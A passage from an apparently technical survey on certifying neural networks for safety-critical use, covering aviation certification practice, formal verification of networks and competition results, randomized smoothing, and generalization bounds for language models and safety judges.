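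*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), takes a similar approach. It calls for assurance that a learned component's contribution to the aircraft is correct with respect to a "validated functional intent", and that the component does not contribute to a dangerous failure. The component's requirements state the intent, and the training data encode the lower-level requirements, so the data must contain enough valid examples of each required behaviour.

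An engineer can check a network against its component's requirements even if no single weight traces to any of them. This is a good answer to the complaint that there is nothing to check a network against. Engineers likewise check a steel beam's strength without looking for a purpose in each grain of the metal.

Data are a poor substitute for a detailed specification, though, because they don't specify what should happen between the examples. Suppose the training data for the heating coil pair the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with the outputs 0, 1 and 0. The three-neuron network fits all three examples perfectly, but so could a network that outputs 5 amperes at x = 0.5. The program that distinguished bears from dogs by the snow in the background had the same problem on a larger scale, because its training photographs were consistent with both the rule its developers intended and one they didn't.

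More examples narrow the gaps, but no one can sample every possible input. Agogino and colleagues conclude that engineers can learn only by testing how well a model performs on new inputs. Even if the argument begins with a clear statement of intent, it therefore still depends on testing and has the same limits. EASA asks developers for generalization bounds, which could give this step some mathematical support.

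Agogino and colleagues identify two further gaps. For some functions, such as perception, engineers cannot trace data back to higher-level requirements as easily as they can ordinary code. The usual measures of a model's performance are also hard to relate to safety objectives. For example, a model with a low average steering error can still occasionally make an error large enough to take the aircraft off the runway.

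EASA's latest proposal apparently offers a replacement for tracing. According to a blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the proposal treats the operational domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers who can't show that a particular rule produced an output can at least show that the system produced it under conditions they had declared it could handle. This helps rule out strange inputs, but it is a much weaker check than tracing, because the system can still give the wrong answer to an input well inside the domain. Describing the domain properly is also difficult. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about how a system will operate into evidence about the network.

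Luettig and colleagues tried both EASA's process and the Overarching Properties on a real design. Their network identifies which LED is connected to an aircraft's electronics from how the voltage changes with the current. Mistaking another device for an LED could start a fire. They met key objectives of EASA's process, but many others didn't apply because EASA had written them with human users in mind. The Overarching Properties helped them find several reasons to doubt their machine-learning technology. So the questions about intent, correctness and innocuity remain useful for a trained network, even where engineers can't yet answer all of them.

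### A network that copies a known function

Some networks have an unusually good specification because they imitate a function that engineers already have. For example, Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level tool suggests the best cruising altitude to pilots. A conventional algorithm can do this but needs a lot of computation, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network. The algorithm can serve as the network's specification, since engineers can run both on any input and check whether the answers agree. They can't do this for a network that interprets camera images of a runway.

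Collins deliberately chose a function with little at stake. The tool only gives advice and the pilot always decides, so it is at level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how the company took the tool to the FAA through the Issue Paper process, in which the FAA and a manufacturer agree how a novel design can show that it meets existing regulations. Collins submitted a white paper with three kinds of information:

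- the network's design and intended use, including the conditions in which it is meant to operate;
- the training data, how Collins collected and prepared them, and the training procedure with its tools and settings;
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

The FAA and Collins agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the regulations. An approved Issue Paper records the agreement, which applies to several of the FAA's standards for aircraft equipment. The FAA didn't relax the level of assurance on the grounds that the network was only one part of a larger piece of software. This account comes partly from the applicant, since Cofer works for Collins.

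The case shows that a regulator can accept a component whose weights nobody wrote. It is much less informative about first-principles claims, because the evidence consisted of documentation and tests. The FAA could also approve the approach without anyone showing the hardest of the Overarching Properties, that the network contained nothing harmful beyond its requirements. This was possible because, as Cofer's slides explain, regulators treat level D software as a black box. Developers test that it meets its requirements, and the process does not address unintended functions.

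Cofer thinks that simple networks could eventually reach higher assurance levels, perhaps even level A. He means networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, each with a known minimum and maximum. Developers would have to justify the claim that the network has no unintended behaviour, using formal methods, ordinary mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data. He expects this to work for a function like choosing a flight level, but not yet for complex networks such as those that process images. Neither EASA's 2024 guidance nor the planned first release of ED-324 allows such a network at level A.

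Cofer suggests rounding each input to a fixed set of values before it reaches the network. Four inputs with 100 possible values each have 100 million combinations, and a computer can compare the network with the original algorithm on every one. If the aircraft rounds its inputs the same way, the network will never receive a combination that engineers haven't checked. This amounts to a proof that requires no understanding of the weights. But images have too many inputs for this method. Even a grey image of 10 by 10 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has more than 10^240 possible versions. To prove anything about a network that takes images, engineers need a way to check whole regions of inputs at once.

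## Proving what a network does over a set of inputs

A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to prove something about every input in a set at once. It takes a network f, a set of inputs S and a property P, and has to settle whether

for every x in S, f(x) satisfies P

The verifier may prove this, find a counterexample (an input in S whose output violates P), or run out of time. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. The case-by-case argument about the heating coil was a small proof of this kind, where S was the entire number line and P was that the output is at most 1.

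For larger networks, the hard parts are the amount of calculation and finding properties that are worth proving.

### Local robustness

Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a cat, but it's easy to write down that a tiny change to a picture shouldn't change the answer. This property is local robustness, and much of the work on verifying image networks is about it. Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, describe it through the smallest change δ to an input x that alters the network's prediction. To prove robustness at a given δ, a verifier has to show that

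for every x′ within distance δ of x, f gives x′ the same label as x

A common measure of distance is the largest change to any single input value. If each value has 256 levels of brightness, δ = 2/255 lets each one move up or down by as many as two levels, independently of the rest. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, which allows up to about 10^2147 different pictures. Researchers have known for more than a decade that these often include one that looks the same as the original to a person but that the network labels differently.

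A classifier gives each label a score and picks the label with the highest one, so the verifier has to show that the original label's score stays above every other score throughout the region. Sometimes a weaker property is enough. Grese and Pasareanu give the example of a network that predicts whether a driver will react slowly, at medium speed or fast. Engineers might only want to prove that no small change to the input turns "fast" into "slow".

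### Bounding the output by hand

The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU(z) is max(0, z), has a maximum of 1 when x is between −1 and 1, because one term is always zero and the other equals the size of x. This is easy to see in such a small network but wouldn't be in one with millions of neurons, so verifiers use mechanical methods that go through the network layer by layer.

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, keeps only the lowest and highest value each neuron can take. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but twice as large as it needs to be, because it allows both terms to reach 1 together, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

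Linear relaxation also keeps track of how each neuron depends on x. If a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The right-hand side is the straight line joining the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. With l = −1 and u = 1, it gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines makes x cancel:

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

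This is the exact maximum. Splitting the problem by the sign of x gives the same result, because the output is x when x ≥ 0 and −x when x ≤ 0, and neither exceeds 1.

Linear relaxation is rarely this lucky. The heating coil's network is ReLU(2x + 1) − 3·ReLU(x), and its true maximum is also 1. For x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 3. For linear relaxation, the line above gives ReLU(2x + 1) ≤ 1.5x + 1.5. The second term has a minus sign, so the verifier needs a line that stays below ReLU(x), and any line αx with α between 0 and 1 will do. The best choice is α = 0.5, which gives

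f(x) ≤ 1.5x + 1.5 − 1.5x = 1.5

So the bound exceeds the wire's limit of 1, even though the network's output never does. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) call such a result a false alarm in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. The bound alone leaves open whether the output can exceed 1, but splitting on the sign of x shows that it can't. For x ≤ 0, the second term vanishes and the line for the first becomes x + 1, which is at most 1. For x ≥ 0, both neurons are active and the output is exactly 1 − x, which is also at most 1.

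Other verifiers use zonotopes, which are many-sided shapes that also record how different neurons depend on the same input. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the condition that makes all such methods sound: the shape calculated for each layer must contain every output the layer can produce. If every point in the final shape satisfies the property, the network satisfies it too.

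### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines these methods:

1. Calculate bounds on the output over the whole set. If they satisfy the property, it is proved.
2. If they don't, search for a counterexample. If one turns up, the property is false.
3. If neither works, pick an undecided neuron, meaning one whose input could be negative or positive, and split the problem into those two cases. Then start again with each.

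Each split replaces a ReLU's bend with a straight piece, so the bounds get tighter. When a case has no undecided neurons left, the network is linear there and the verifier can find its maximum exactly. But each split can double the number of cases, so k undecided neurons may produce 2^k cases. Verifiers remain practical because good bounds often settle a case after a few splits, along with all the smaller cases it contains. The coil's network needed only one split.

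Probably no method can always avoid this explosion. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a verifier called Reluplex and proved that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. This means a counterexample is easy to check, but a method that always found one quickly when one existed could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

One of those problems is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". ReLU neurons can encode it, with 1 for true and 0 for false. ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if the values break that condition and 0 if they satisfy it. ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so it detects values that are neither true nor false. A network can add up the first kind of expression over all the conditions and the second over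 all the variables. Some input makes both totals zero exactly when all the conditions can be satisfied together. A fast verifier could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

Until recently, many theorists believed something stronger, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Through encodings like this one, the hypothesis implied that verifying ReLU networks also takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported on their blog, *Computational Complexity*, so lower bounds that assumed it have lost their support.

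The new algorithm has had little practical effect on verification so far. According to Aaronson (2026), it takes roughly exp(n/√log n) time for n variables. For a million variables, √log n is about 3.7, so the exponent is still around 270,000, ignoring constants. No one yet knows whether P equals NP, which would mean that every NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm.

### What verifiers can settle in 2026

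Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 at a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Thirteen tools took part, up from seven the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 main track had 3,373 questions, each made up of a network, a property and a time limit.

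The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 per cent of them. The α refers to choosing slopes like the 0.5 above, and the β to including the splits in the bounds. A deliberately simple entry, which searches for counterexamples and then calculates bounds without splitting, settled 46 per cent. The difference is a fair measure of how much branch and bound and years of engineering have added.

The winner's results on some of the benchmarks were:

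| Benchmark | Weights per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft steering | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 100% |
| safeNLP, chatbot questions | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 | 100% |
| MetaRoom, camera movement | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 | 99% |
| TinyImageNet, photographs | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100, photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 | 80% |
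| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 | 61.5% |
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

A property counts as settled whether it is proved true or shown to be false. For the chatbot questions, 61 per cent of the properties turned out to be false, and no tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks. The rows don't rank the benchmarks by difficulty, because the people who proposed the benchmarks chose the questions. For the photographs in CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, for example, they left out cases that a basic method could already prove.

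Still, the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. All 18 questions about VGG-16 have been answered, but 77 remain open for vision transformers some 2,000 times smaller. Even networks that compute the same function can need very different amounts of work to verify. In the Relusplitter benchmark, networks are deliberately made harder to verify by rewriting them with more undecided neurons, without changing the function they compute.

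### How much the proofs cover

ACAS Xu is the standard example of successful verification. Its 45 networks advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons in six layers, five inputs describing the situation and five possible advisories. There are ten properties to verify, including the earlier example specification about a distant, slow aircraft. Researchers check four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for 186 questions in total. Verification originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions within a limit of about two minutes per question.

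These proofs cover large regions that a pilot would recognize, such as every situation in which the other aircraft is beyond a certain distance. This is possible because there are only five inputs, each a physical quantity. Collins Aerospace has contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component, with properties such as requiring the estimate to fall in a given range whenever the inputs are in a specified range. Seven tools settled all 62 properties, proving 45 and refuting 17. For some small control systems with two to six state variables, three tools settled whether a safety condition holds across the entire bounded state space.

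VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, classifies photographs and has 138 million weights. Its 18 properties concern changes to the pixels of particular photographs. Some allow only one pixel to change, and others allow all 150,528 input values to change. Together, the 18 proofs cover almost none of the possible photographs. In MetaRoom, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a 4,000th of a degree, which is probably less than a robot's camera shakes while the robot is standing still.

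One way around the pixel problem is to put an image generator in front of the network. One benchmark does this for a system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The generator turns the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for variations in the surroundings, into a camera image, which the steering network takes as input. The combined network has only four inputs, so engineers can state a property in terms of where the aircraft is, and nine tools settled all 60 questions. But the proof covers only images the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover rain on the lens if the generator never draws rain.

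### From the theorem to the machine

Like the proof for the heating coil, most of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, so rounding can undermine them. In the usual 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the 1 is rounded away, but 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. So the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines that add numbers in a different order.

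This has caused trouble even in the competition. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the input limits by no more than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, because one tool could prove the property while another found a "counterexample" slightly outside the allowed region. The 2026 rules require the input to meet the limits exactly and to be tested with one fixed version of a single program. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on details of how the network runs.

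A verifier can account for rounding errors by including them in its bounds, as the French tool PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor. Alternatively, engineers can prove the property with a margin and show separately that rounding errors are smaller than that margin. If the wire in the heating coil can take 1.1 amperes and the proof shows that the current is at most 1, rounding errors in the seventh digit hardly matter. Storing weights with fewer digits to save memory introduces larger errors, which the zonotope methods above can also bound.

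Bugs in the verifier are more worrying. A false counterexample is easy to expose, since anyone can run the network on it, but a false proof goes unnoticed unless someone finds a counterexample. The α,β-CROWN team therefore proposed SoundnessBench, which includes properties built to be false, with counterexamples that the usual search methods have trouble finding. Of the 60 questions in 2026, α,β-CROWN answered 59 correctly and received one penalty, its only one in the main track. NeuralSAT, another strong tool, received eight.

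Across the main track, eight of the thirteen tools incurred at least one penalty. Penalties cover both false proofs and reported violations without a valid counterexample, so this count overstates unsoundness. One tool has 955 penalties, which its developer blames on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Most benchmarks, however, can't expose a false proof. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers, while the next best reported 123. ACT settled only 24.5 per cent of the CIFAR-100 questions and had ten penalties elsewhere, though it might have a much better method. The transformer benchmark leaves out properties with easily found counterexamples, so its results can't show whether ACT was right.

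The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 92 per cent of the questions without a penalty. Its two developers built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Trusting a proof from such a verifier means trusting the verifier's code, and unless someone has formally verified that code, the evidence that it is sound comes from testing. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require a written proof for each property that a much smaller program could check.

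### Randomized smoothing

Networks that are too large for these methods can still get a kind of robustness certificate. In randomized smoothing, the system adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the top label has probability p of more than one half, then the answer cannot change within a distance of

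R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The theorem holds because a small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, and the old and new distributions overlap so much that no label's probability can change by more than a known amount. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 0.58.

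The formula doesn't use the network's weights, so it applies to a network of any size. But nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so developers estimate it by sampling. If 100,000 noisy copies of an input all get the same label, developers can say with 99.9 per cent confidence that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95. This is the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule for failure-free tests, with a stricter confidence level. Taking a hundred times as many samples would increase the radius only to about 1.2.

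This sampling is still more trustworthy than the sampling in a safety test, because the developers generate the noise and know its distribution exactly. The certificate comes from applying a theorem to one measured number, much like a calculation that uses a measured melting point.

The guarantee from smoothing applies to the smoothed system, not the original network, so each answer requires many runs of the network. The guaranteed radius is also small for large images. If a change of total size 0.95 is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a VGG-16 input, scaled from 0 to 1, each value changes by less than one brightness level out of 256.

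### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, networks whose attention layers compare the words of a text by multiplying two quantities, q and k, that both depend on the input. Planes fit this product badly because it is curved everywhere, whereas a ReLU has only one bend. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, the simple planar upper bounds on their product are qk ≤ q and qk ≤ k. At q = k = 0.5, both bounds give 0.5, but the product is 0.25.

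Liu and colleagues combine such bounds by taking whichever is smaller. The smaller of two bounds, q and k, equals q − ReLU(q − k), so verifiers can use all their existing techniques for ReLUs. This gave tighter results on most of 1,400 tasks, but the networks were small ones, including TinyBERT, that classify text as positive or negative. Liu and colleagues describe the verification of transformers as "at a very early stage".

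Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) have worked with the largest model so far. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, they calculated certificates for the whole of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. Each certificate states that the predicted next word stays the same under small changes to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. For changes within a radius of 0.002, 40 to 54 per cent of cases got a certificate, depending on how cautious the calculation was.

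This is real progress, but these certificates are weaker than they sound. The radii of 0.001 and 0.002 are about 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest other word, so no certificate covers changing a single word. Part of the calculation for the whole network also relies on an error estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor of 2. Zhang and colleagues found no counterexample in 450 checks, but the estimate is still an engineering judgment, not a proof.

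Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, let the input vary over all the synonyms of each word, which is much closer to what people care about. They analysed each layer separately because verifiers can't yet handle such a set across a full language model. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next word in 21 per cent of cases. A better verifier couldn't prove robustness for those sentences, because the property is false there. It's also unclear whether the property should hold, since a different word can reasonably call for a different continuation.

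The safeNLP benchmark contains two small classifiers, meant as filters, that recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human or asks it for medical advice. Verifiers can handle them easily. But each classifier receives 30 numbers that a language model has calculated from the sentence, and the proof begins with those numbers. The proof covers a rewording of the question only if its numbers fall inside the verified region, and researchers have checked this only for the rewordings they generated.

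### What a proof is worth without design intent

The ACAS Xu results answer much of the objection about design intent. Verifiers proved or disproved properties over whole regions of inputs, even though nobody knows what any of the 300 neurons is for.

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) were much more pessimistic in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. They thought traditional methods were unlikely to scale to modern networks and put the limit for methods that calculate bounds at about 10,000 hidden neurons. The VGG-16 results far exceed that limit. The paper's other arguments have held up better. Learned components usually lack specifications, and nobody can list everything a system will encounter in an open environment.

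Local robustness needs no separate specification because it uses the network's own answer as the standard. A proof of robustness therefore doesn't show that the answer is correct, and even a network that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust. If a runway detector misjudges the angle of a wet runway by three degrees, a verifier may be able to prove that it makes the same mistake on every nearby image. Even when the network labels the test image correctly, the proof covers only a small region around that image, and a photograph taken a second later will normally fall outside that region.

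Researchers have tried to enlarge the regions. Grese and Pasareanu describe a method that groups similar examples with the same label and then verifies a region around the centre of each group. They suggest that a running system rely on the network's output only when the input falls inside one of these regions. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) addresses robustness across all inputs rather than near chosen ones. However, no classifier with more than one label can give the same answer everywhere, since its answer has to change somewhere between an image of a cat and an image of a dog.

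Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. In one set of networks from the 2026 competition trained this way, a classifier of small pictures labels 83.5 per cent of test pictures correctly. For 66 per cent of the test pictures, α,β-CROWN could also prove that the label stays correct under any change of up to two brightness levels per value. When the training and the proofs allow for eight levels, the figures fall to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. All these networks have failure rates far above one in a billion.

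Even the 66 per cent is an average over 10,000 test pictures rather than a worst-case claim, though each certificate is a proof about one picture. To say how many future pictures the network will get right, with or without a certificate, developers need an argument for generalising from the examples they have to ones they haven't seen.

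## Bounds on error from learning theory

Low error on the training data does not by itself show that a model will do well on new data. A program that stores every training photograph with its label, and answers "cat" to everything else, makes no training errors but is useless on new photographs. A generalization bound adds a margin to the training error to account for new data. In the simplest useful bound, this margin grows with the length of the model's shortest description. The memorizing program gets a large margin because its description has to contain the whole list of labels.

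### Deriving the compression bound

Suppose developers fix a model before seeing any data, then run it on n independent examples and count the share it gets wrong. Its true error is the share it would get wrong over the whole source. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits the chance that the sample flatters the model by t or more:

P(true error − observed error ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

With 10,000 examples, the chance of flattery by two percentage points is at most about one in 3,000.

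Training, however, uses the examples to choose the model, searching an enormous number of possible models for one that does well on them. With so many candidates, one may do well by luck. If 1,000 people each toss a coin ten times, any one person has about one chance in 1,000 of getting ten heads, but the chance that at least one of them does is 62 per cent.

The remedy is to share out the permitted chance of failure, δ, among all possible models beforehand. Developers choose a code that gives every model a binary name, with no name forming the beginning of another. The names 0, 10, 110 and 111 are an example. If a name has L bits, it counts for 2^(−L), and these amounts never add up to more than 1. (Here they are a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth.) So if each model gets the share δ · 2^(−L), the chance that any model at all exceeds its limit is at most δ. Setting Hoeffding's expression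 equal to that share,

e^(−2nt²) = δ · 2^(−L)

and solving for t gives the compression bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every model at once,

true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

The bound holds however training found the model, because it covers every model training could have found. But developers must choose the code for describing models before they see the data. Otherwise they could give their finished model the code "1" and claim that L = 1.

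The heating coil's network has seven weights in all. At eight bits each, L is 56. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound adds 4.6 percentage points to the training error. Larger models cost more. For L = 1 million bits and n = 10 million examples, the calculation is

√((693,147 + 3) / 20,000,000) ≈ 0.186

so a model with 2 per cent training error has a true error of at most 20.6 per cent. A million bits is only 125 kilobytes, much less than one phone photograph.

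If the model makes no training errors, a sharper version applies. A model with true error ε gets all n examples right with probability at most e^(−εn), and the same sharing-out gives

true error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

In the example this lowers the bound from 18.6 to 6.9 per cent, which is still far above aviation's figure of one in a billion, taken here per output. Certifying that figure takes about 3 billion samples even at L = 0, with a single model fixed in advance and no observed errors, the same number the 3/n rule gives for failure-free tests. At L = 1 million bits, it takes nearly 700 trillion samples.

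### PAC-Bayes

The compression bound charges for naming one exact model, even when many others would do equally well. PAC-Bayes bounds remove some of that waste. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) Developers choose a prior P before seeing the data, which is a distribution over possible models, and training produces another distribution, Q. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

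average true error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n))

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q/P) over models drawn from Q. It measures how far the data have moved Q from the prior P. If Q is a single model to which the prior gives probability 2^(−L), the divergence is L ln 2, and the bound becomes the compression bound with a slightly larger confidence term.

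Suppose a weight can take 256 values, all equally likely under the prior. Specifying one value takes eight bits. If any of 16 neighbouring values works just as well, Q can spread evenly over them, which takes only log₂(256/16), or four, bits. For a million such weights, the total falls from eight million bits to four million.

With this saving, the guarantee covers only the average over Q, as though the system drew a fresh model for every prediction. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) gets a similar saving for a single fixed model by adding up the prior probabilities of all versions that behave identically. In one small exhaustive experiment with 3-by-3 weight matrices, specifying a particular version took 15.3 bits, while specifying its behaviour took 11.9, because ten versions shared that behaviour. Nobody can list all the versions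 of a large network, so the method has to rely on partial checks and fresh samples.

The theorem applies even though no one designed the weights individually, because it doesn't require knowing what any weight is for. It depends on the network's structure only through a length.

### From vacuous bounds to language models

For decades, the standard bounds were based on what a whole class of models could fit. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, for example, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary image networks can fit random labels, which no model can learn to predict. A bound based only on what the architecture can fit must therefore also hold for a network that has merely memorized random labels. Such bounds are usually vacuous for neural networks, meaning they allow an error rate of 100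 per cent, or at least one no better than guessing.

The compression bound can be much lower for a network that has found a real pattern than for one that has memorized random labels. Memorizing n random yes-or-no labels takes about n bits, and setting L = n in the formula gives an error bound of √(ln 2 / 2), or 59 per cent, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. A network that has found a real pattern may have a much shorter description, and so a smaller L.

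Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces how researchers used this to calculate numerical bounds. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy calculated PAC-Bayes bounds for networks that read handwritten digits. These were meaningful for the true labels and vacuous for random ones, as they should be. By 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues had shown with 95 per cent confidence that a network with millions of weights misclassified at most 16.6 per cent of small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues produced the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models.

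To compute the bound, one trains the model by any method, measures its training error, compresses the model file, and enters the compressed file's size into the formula, plus a small amount for recording its length.

### Requential coding for language models

Compressing the stored weights works poorly for very large models, because even at four bits per weight the total is large. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a model through its training. A teacher model learns from real text, while a student model learns only from text it generates itself. At each step the student generates a numbered series of candidate batches from a shared source of random numbers, and the teacher picks one. The student trains on that batch, and the code records only its number. Anyone who has the student's starting point, the training rule and the list of choices can rebuild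 the student exactly.

Encoding the choice of one of the student's candidates takes about as many bits as the divergence between teacher and student. If both models assign equal probability to rain and sun, the first candidate can be used, and the choice carries almost no information. If the teacher always predicts rain while the student assigns equal probability to both, the student needs two tries on average to produce rain, and the choice takes about one bit. The total number of bits depends on how much the student has learned from the teacher rather than on how many weights the student has.

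Qiu and colleagues tested models with up to a billion weights. With about 20 tokens (words or word-pieces) of training text per weight, the usual ratio for efficient training, the code came to roughly one bit per weight. For a 247-million-weight model that predicts text character by character, they certified that expected loss exceeds training loss by at most 0.26 nats, so the probability the model gives the correct next character is, on geometric average, at most about 23 per cent lower than on its training data. The bounds also tighten as models grow, becoming increasingly better than those from four-bit compression.

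The bound applies to loss per token, after a small adjustment that keeps the model from giving any token a probability near zero. The loss is averaged over possible next tokens, given the preceding text in the training data. It doesn't measure how often the model gives harmful answers, and a model can predict text very well, including text nobody wants it to write.

The certificate applies only to the student, so developers who have trained a model in the ordinary way would have to distil it into a student and deploy the student instead. Qiu and colleagues calculate the length of the code, usually without producing it, since finding the right candidates could take an astronomical number of tries. The bound still holds, because it requires only that such a code exists.

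### Bounds on accuracy and on safety judgments

A short description is easier to get if developers start from an existing model and describe only the change. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) did this for Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a program checks each answer, for instance by running the model's code, and the model gets a reward if the answer is right.

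Zhu and colleagues trained a teacher model with a large adjustment to its weights, then trained a student model to imitate it with a tiny adjustment. They rounded each number in the student's adjustment to one of five values. On average, the student's adjustment was 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher's, and the student kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's accuracy.

The bound is a lower limit on expected accuracy over new questions of the same kind. Language models generate text partly at random, so the proof has to account for randomness in the answers as well as in the questions. It treats the random numbers behind each answer as an additional input, which makes the model a fixed function. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the certified accuracy was 6 to 11 per cent below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 per cent above that of the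 original model.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) comes closest to a safety claim. Its judges are language models that classify another model's answers as safe or unsafe. The paper bounds the share of wrong classifications and the Brier risk, the average squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the correct label (0 or 1). The Brier risk matters when a system blocks answers whose stated probability of being unsafe exceeds a threshold.

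Researchers adapted existing safety judges with extremely small adjustments. For one judge with 8 billion weights, the smallest adjustment takes 80 bits, the same as a ten-letter word in a text file. On BeaverTails, a collection of 300,567 labelled examples, the best certificate for these adjustments limits the error to 16.9 per cent, and the measured test error was 16.2 per cent. The simple formula is enough to explain this gap, since 80 bits spread over that many examples add only about one percentage point. Standard adjustments gave better judges, with test errors near 14 per cent, but they took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits and produced no useful certificate. Developers therefore give up some accuracy to get a guarantee, which is an odd trade-off for a safety component.

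A judge that misclassifies one answer in six also has an error rate far above the failure rates that safety engineers want. The 16.9 per cent covers all answers together, so the judge could misclassify every answer to a request about poisons and still satisfy the certificate, if such requests are rare enough.

Developers could count only dangerous mistakes as errors. If an 80-bit judge made no such mistakes on 58,000 independent training examples, the zero-error formula would limit their true rate to one in a thousand. This is probably the most promising use of these bounds in a safety case. It still depends on people labelling the dangerous cases correctly, because the labels have to specify the intended behaviour, which the weights do not.

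All bounds that start from an existing model require that model to be independent of the examples used for certification. Lamb and colleagues state this condition, but it is easy to overlook. Much of the data in these studies is public. Some of the mathematics questions that Zhu and colleagues used, for example, come from a collection published in 2024, and a newer base model may well have been trained on them. If it was, the description of the change leaves out information the base model had already learned, and the theorem no longer applies as stated.

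### Certifying the model that developers actually use

Than and Phan (2025) complain in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that bounds of this kind usually apply to a modified copy of the network, such as a compressed or retrained one. The original has no guarantee unless someone also bounds the difference between the two. The complaint is fair, but developers can avoid the problem by deploying the copy.

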